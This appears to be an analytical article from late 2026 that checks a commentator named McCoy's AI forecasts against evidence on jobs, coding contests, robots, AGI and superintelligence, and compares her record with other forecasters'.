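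In February 2025 McCoy said that "insider leaks" supported her forecast, and that even cautious leaders admitted superintelligence was near. She did not identify the leaks, but the leaders had made bold statements the month before. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful AI in two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Those two forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. McCoy's date, 2027, is the earliest in that range, and she applied it to superintelligence, which is a bigger claim than AGI.

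Lab leaders are worth listening to because they see models before the public does, know what their companies will train next, and can help make a forecast come true by spending money on it. But they also gain when people believe AGI is near, because investors will pay more for a company that seems two years away from automating research than for one that seems 20 years away. On the livestream, Altman said OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue to support its commitments, and that selling shares to the public was its most likely path.

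Their statements are most convincing when they go against that interest. When a viewer asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, Pachocki said he expected rapid progress but that the company had not been withholding "something extremely crazy", and Altman agreed. If OpenAI had no hidden breakthrough in October 2025, its insiders are unlikely to have been leaking one in February.

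The leaders know less about how quickly other companies will change. Asked when AI would cause massive job losses, Pachocki said that integrations and interfaces were now a bigger obstacle to models doing many intellectual jobs than a lack of raw intelligence. He expected automation "over the next years" but named no date. McCoy may know more about this than he does, because her firm installs these systems for businesses. She told Povolni that agent workflows promoted on other channels can break at the last step because nobody has tried them in a real business. This first-hand evidence suggests a slower change than the overnight collapse of office work she forecast for 2025.

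## How the forecasts stand in December 2026

McCoy's forecasts about office jobs have failed, but her forecast about programming was close. Several of her biggest claims, including superintelligence in 2027, have deadlines at least a year away. In the table, each deadline is the end of the year listed unless a month is given, and AGI is used as McCoy defined it in 2024.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Evidence |
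|---|---|---|---|
| Automation cliff in administrative jobs | 2025 | Wrong | US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026 is far too low for the loss of about 18 million jobs |
| All human resources jobs vanish | 2025 | Wrong | Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 US layoffs across all occupations since May 2023; human resources employs over a million |
| All administrative jobs "could" vanish | 2026 | Too vague to score | "Could" fits any outcome |
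| AI replaces "forgivable jobs" | 2025 | Too vague to score | No list of the jobs |
| Agents transform every industry | 2025 | Too vague to score | No measure of "transform" |
| Fortune 500 managers oversee AI "employees" | 2025 | Too vague to score | Might mean one company or 500 |
| AI outranks every human programmer | 2025 | Partly right | AI beat every team at one world final and came second at another |
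| Humanoid robots, and utility robots for $2,000 | 2026 | Partly right | Humanoids are on sale, but the cheapest do little useful work |
| Mass deployment of robots | 2026 | Too vague to score | No number of robots |
| AGI has arrived, in GPT-5 | February 2025 | Wrong | A year later, leading models still failed puzzles that people could solve |
| AGI is here and nobody has noticed | February 2025 | Too vague to score | No definition |
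| AGI is "months" away | 2025 | Wrong | As for GPT-5 |
| AGI | 2027 | Not yet due | Likely or unlikely, depending on the definition |
| OpenAI has AI research interns | September 2026 | Right | OpenAI announced them that month |
| Superintelligence | 2027 | Not yet due | Less likely than AGI by the same date |
| OpenAI fully automates AI research | March 2028 | Not yet due | OpenAI still has the goal |
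| AI surpasses human intelligence | 2029 | Not yet due | Close to Hassabis's current forecast for AGI |
| AGI, "within a decade" | 2034 | Not yet due | Most current forecasts are earlier |
| Universal basic income in the United States | 2035 | Not yet due | None yet |
| All human work vanishes | 2060 to 2100 | Not yet due | None yet |
| An AI system advises the US government | "Coming years" | Too vague to score | No deadline |

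### Office jobs

In March 2025, McCoy wrote that human resources and administrative roles would be "gone" by 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 18 million office and administrative support workers in 2024, including secretaries, bookkeeping clerks and customer service representatives. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. That is about 7 million people, so even if all of them had been office workers, most office workers would still have jobs.

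The unemployment rate can't settle the matter because human resources employs only a little over a million Americans. Goldman Sachs's layoff count is more useful. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Even if all of those people had worked in human resources, more than four-fifths of the profession would remain.

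The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it misses companies that stop hiring due to AI but lay nobody off. McCoy covered a hiring freeze of this kind in February 2025, when Salesforce announced one for engineers. Hiring across the US economy had stalled by November 2026, so AI may be doing more damage to employment than the count shows. The damage would still have to be many times greater than the count shows for McCoy to be right.

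Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. McCoy was right to expect trouble in office work, and her old field, content marketing, is among those affected. Data centres have also created work, and Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to them are 319,000 above trend.

Companies were also using AI for much less of their work than the word "cliff" implies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than most forecasters had expected, but in February 2025 McCoy had written of AI "automating up to 90% of tasks". She may have meant what AI could do in a well-run business rather than what most businesses would do within ten months.

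Her own company hired people during this period. She told Povolni that her video production team had grown from one person to four, all full-time. First Movers had built chatbots that could close sales, but not for expensive contracts, and she saw no sign that the need for good people was going away.

### Programming

McCoy, repeating a prediction from Altman, forecast that AI would rank first in the world at coding by the end of 2025. Two contests that year came close to testing this directly.

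At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, finalists had ten hours to find the best solution they could to one optimisation problem. OpenAI's entry came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who once worked for the company. In September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the ICPC world finals, where university teams of three have five hours. The best human team solved 11, and Google's system solved 10.

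The forecast was right about the ICPC but narrowly wrong about AtCoder, where one person beat the AI. Both results were remarkable for a technology that McCoy had described as the millionth-best programmer in 2023. But they don't support her broader claim that AI coders "could surpass all humans". Todd puts the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems, at 53% at the end of 2025.

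AI was further behind on longer work. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd, which was faster progress than most forecasters expected. A model that can do this is very useful to a programmer, but a large software project takes months.

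### Robots

McCoy said that humanoid robots would arrive in 2026, along with utility robots for $2,000, and the year has less than four weeks left. Humanoids were on sale before it began. The Chinese company Unitree offered its R1 from $5,900 in 2025, and 1X, an American-Norwegian company, took orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. Another Chinese company, Noetix, priced its child-sized humanoid, Bumi, at about $1,400, which is less than McCoy's figure for utility robots.

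Bumi is meant for education and entertainment, though, and McCoy's word was "utility". A $2,000 robot can't do a family's laundry. She was right that humanoids would be on the market and roughly right about the price of the simplest ones, but too optimistic about what they could do at that price.

Industrial robots have made better progress. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. One failure in 25 attempts may be tolerable if someone is nearby to correct it, but it would be a nuisance on a line that handles thousands of parts a day. The trial suggests that useful factory humanoids are close, but it was still a trial in November 2026, the year in which McCoy and Shapiro expected mass deployment.

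### AGI under three definitions

By late 2026, AI could do things that would have sounded like one of McCoy's headlines two years earlier. AI systems' scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. That month OpenAI proposed an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

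AI also got much better at unfamiliar puzzles. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test on which people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores in two 2026 posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

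In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

These results make the forecast of AGI by 2027 look much better than it did in early 2025. They don't support McCoy's claims that AGI had already arrived or was months away. In March 2026, the best models still scored under 1% on tasks where ordinary people succeed, so they did not match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman told reporters that it lacked something important for AGI, the ability to keep learning after its release.

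Whether AGI exists now depends on the definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that it had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, notes that recent research papers disagree and that there is no universally accepted definition. Under a loose enough definition, McCoy's claim that AGI was "already here" was right all along, but the same claim about ChatGPT in 2022 would also have been right.

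Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, though it needn't match Einstein or Mozart. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his provisional estimate. AGI hasn't arrived by his definition, but his estimate implies about a two in three chance that the forecast McCoy relayed from unnamed experts, AGI by 2027, will come true.

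Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects it in two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. His forecast implies a date between the second half of 2028 and the end of 2029. If he is right about the date and people adopt his definition, McCoy's forecast of 2027 will be a year or two early and Kurzweil's of 2029 about right.

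The main reason to prefer a stricter definition than Huang's is that a system that can prove a famous theorem may still be unable to do ordinary work reliably. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July podcast essay from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes experiments in which AI managers ran a real cafe and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggled with complex real-world tasks like these, though the autumn's models, which came out after the essay, may do better.

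### Superintelligence and the automated researcher

OpenAI met the first date on the roadmap that McCoy relayed. Chen (2026) reported the announcement on 6 September in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. McCoy deserves some credit for relaying a forecast that came true on time, although OpenAI set the date.

That success makes March 2028 more plausible, but going from an assistant to a system that works alone is a much larger step. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a post that same weekend on the dangers of faster progress, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If companies did slow down, the date could slip even with the technology on schedule, though McCoy had told her readers that computing power would be the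 only limit.

Superintelligence by the end of 2027 can't be more likely than AGI by then, because any superintelligent system could also do what people typically can. Anyone who accepts Legg's 65% estimate for minimal AGI must therefore give McCoy's superintelligence forecast a probability of at most 65%, and probably much less.

### How other forecasters did

McCoy's dates look extreme beside those of academic researchers, but the researchers did badly too. McCoy predicted superintelligence for 2027, a year by which the researchers thought even human-level AI very unlikely. According to *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, the 2,778 who answered the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by then. They gave even odds of it by 2047, and that forecast may yet prove right. But in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which Todd cites,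 the median estimate for AI solving a problem like those on the Millennium list was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, was proved with AI in November 2026.

Todd also scored superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. He found that they and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

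Forecasters who followed AI closely did well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In early 2025, the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Those estimates now look reasonable, or perhaps a little slow.

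The most useful comparison for McCoy is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, as McCoy also predicted. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. If that pace held, superintelligence would arrive between about May 2028 and March 2029, so a forecast with McCoy's headline date may turn out to be only a year or so early.

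But the AI Futures Project's scenario gave intermediate steps that people could check, and the project then checked them itself. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that coding ability, as measured by METR, had advanced at 0.66 times the pace on the scenario's original graph. It also disclosed that the graph contained an error, and that the pace was 1.04 times that of a corrected version. The scenario had slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, at $18 billion a year against about $20 billion. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by late 2025 he had moved it to about 2030. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks such changes for more than a dozen forecasters, which is possible because many of them have published precise forecasts at least twice.

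McCoy's forecasts of how fast AI would improve were more accurate than the typical academic researcher's, but less accurate than those in AI 2027, which specified more precisely what would improve. Her employment forecasts were less accurate than nearly everyone else's. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Why she has no accuracy score

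Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. A 50% forecast would score only 0.25. If the event does happen, the 90% forecast scores 0.01.

McCoy's forecasts can't be properly scored because she attached no probabilities to the ones that have come due. Of the five in the table with a clear verdict, one was right and four were wrong. If she was 90% confident in each, her average Brier score is 0.65, which would make her wildly overconfident. If she was only 60% confident, it is 0.32, which would make her mildly unlucky. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time.

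The results also depend on which forecasts are counted. The table lists the forecasts about administrative jobs and human resources jobs separately, but both failed for the same reason, so one mistake is counted twice. OpenAI made the one successful forecast before McCoy did. Even if the forecasts had included probabilities, five would be too few for a reliable average.

### Missed dates

McCoy is not known to have publicly reviewed a missed date. In February 2025 she called the automation cliff "looming". That December, with two weeks left in the year she had forecast for it, Free Venice Beachhead's *Why you should be very worried about AI, but can’t refuse* (2025) carried a summary of one of her videos in which the cliff was still "looming". Google's Gemini wrote the summary, so the word may not be hers, but she also treated the cliff as still to come in her own late-2025 newsletter.

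In February 2026 Povolni asked McCoy how people would pay for food once AI had replaced their jobs. She talked about basic income and surveillance, but didn't mention that she had expected much of that replacement to have happened by then. She told him she had lost her utopian view of AI, but didn't revisit the dates she had forecast. In the same interview she recalled correctly predicting in 2024 that her former employer's product would fail.

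She may have corrected herself in one of her videos, but that newsletter didn't include a correction. Todd, by contrast, published his worst miss along with his successes. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by December 2027, an estimate he called "woefully off".
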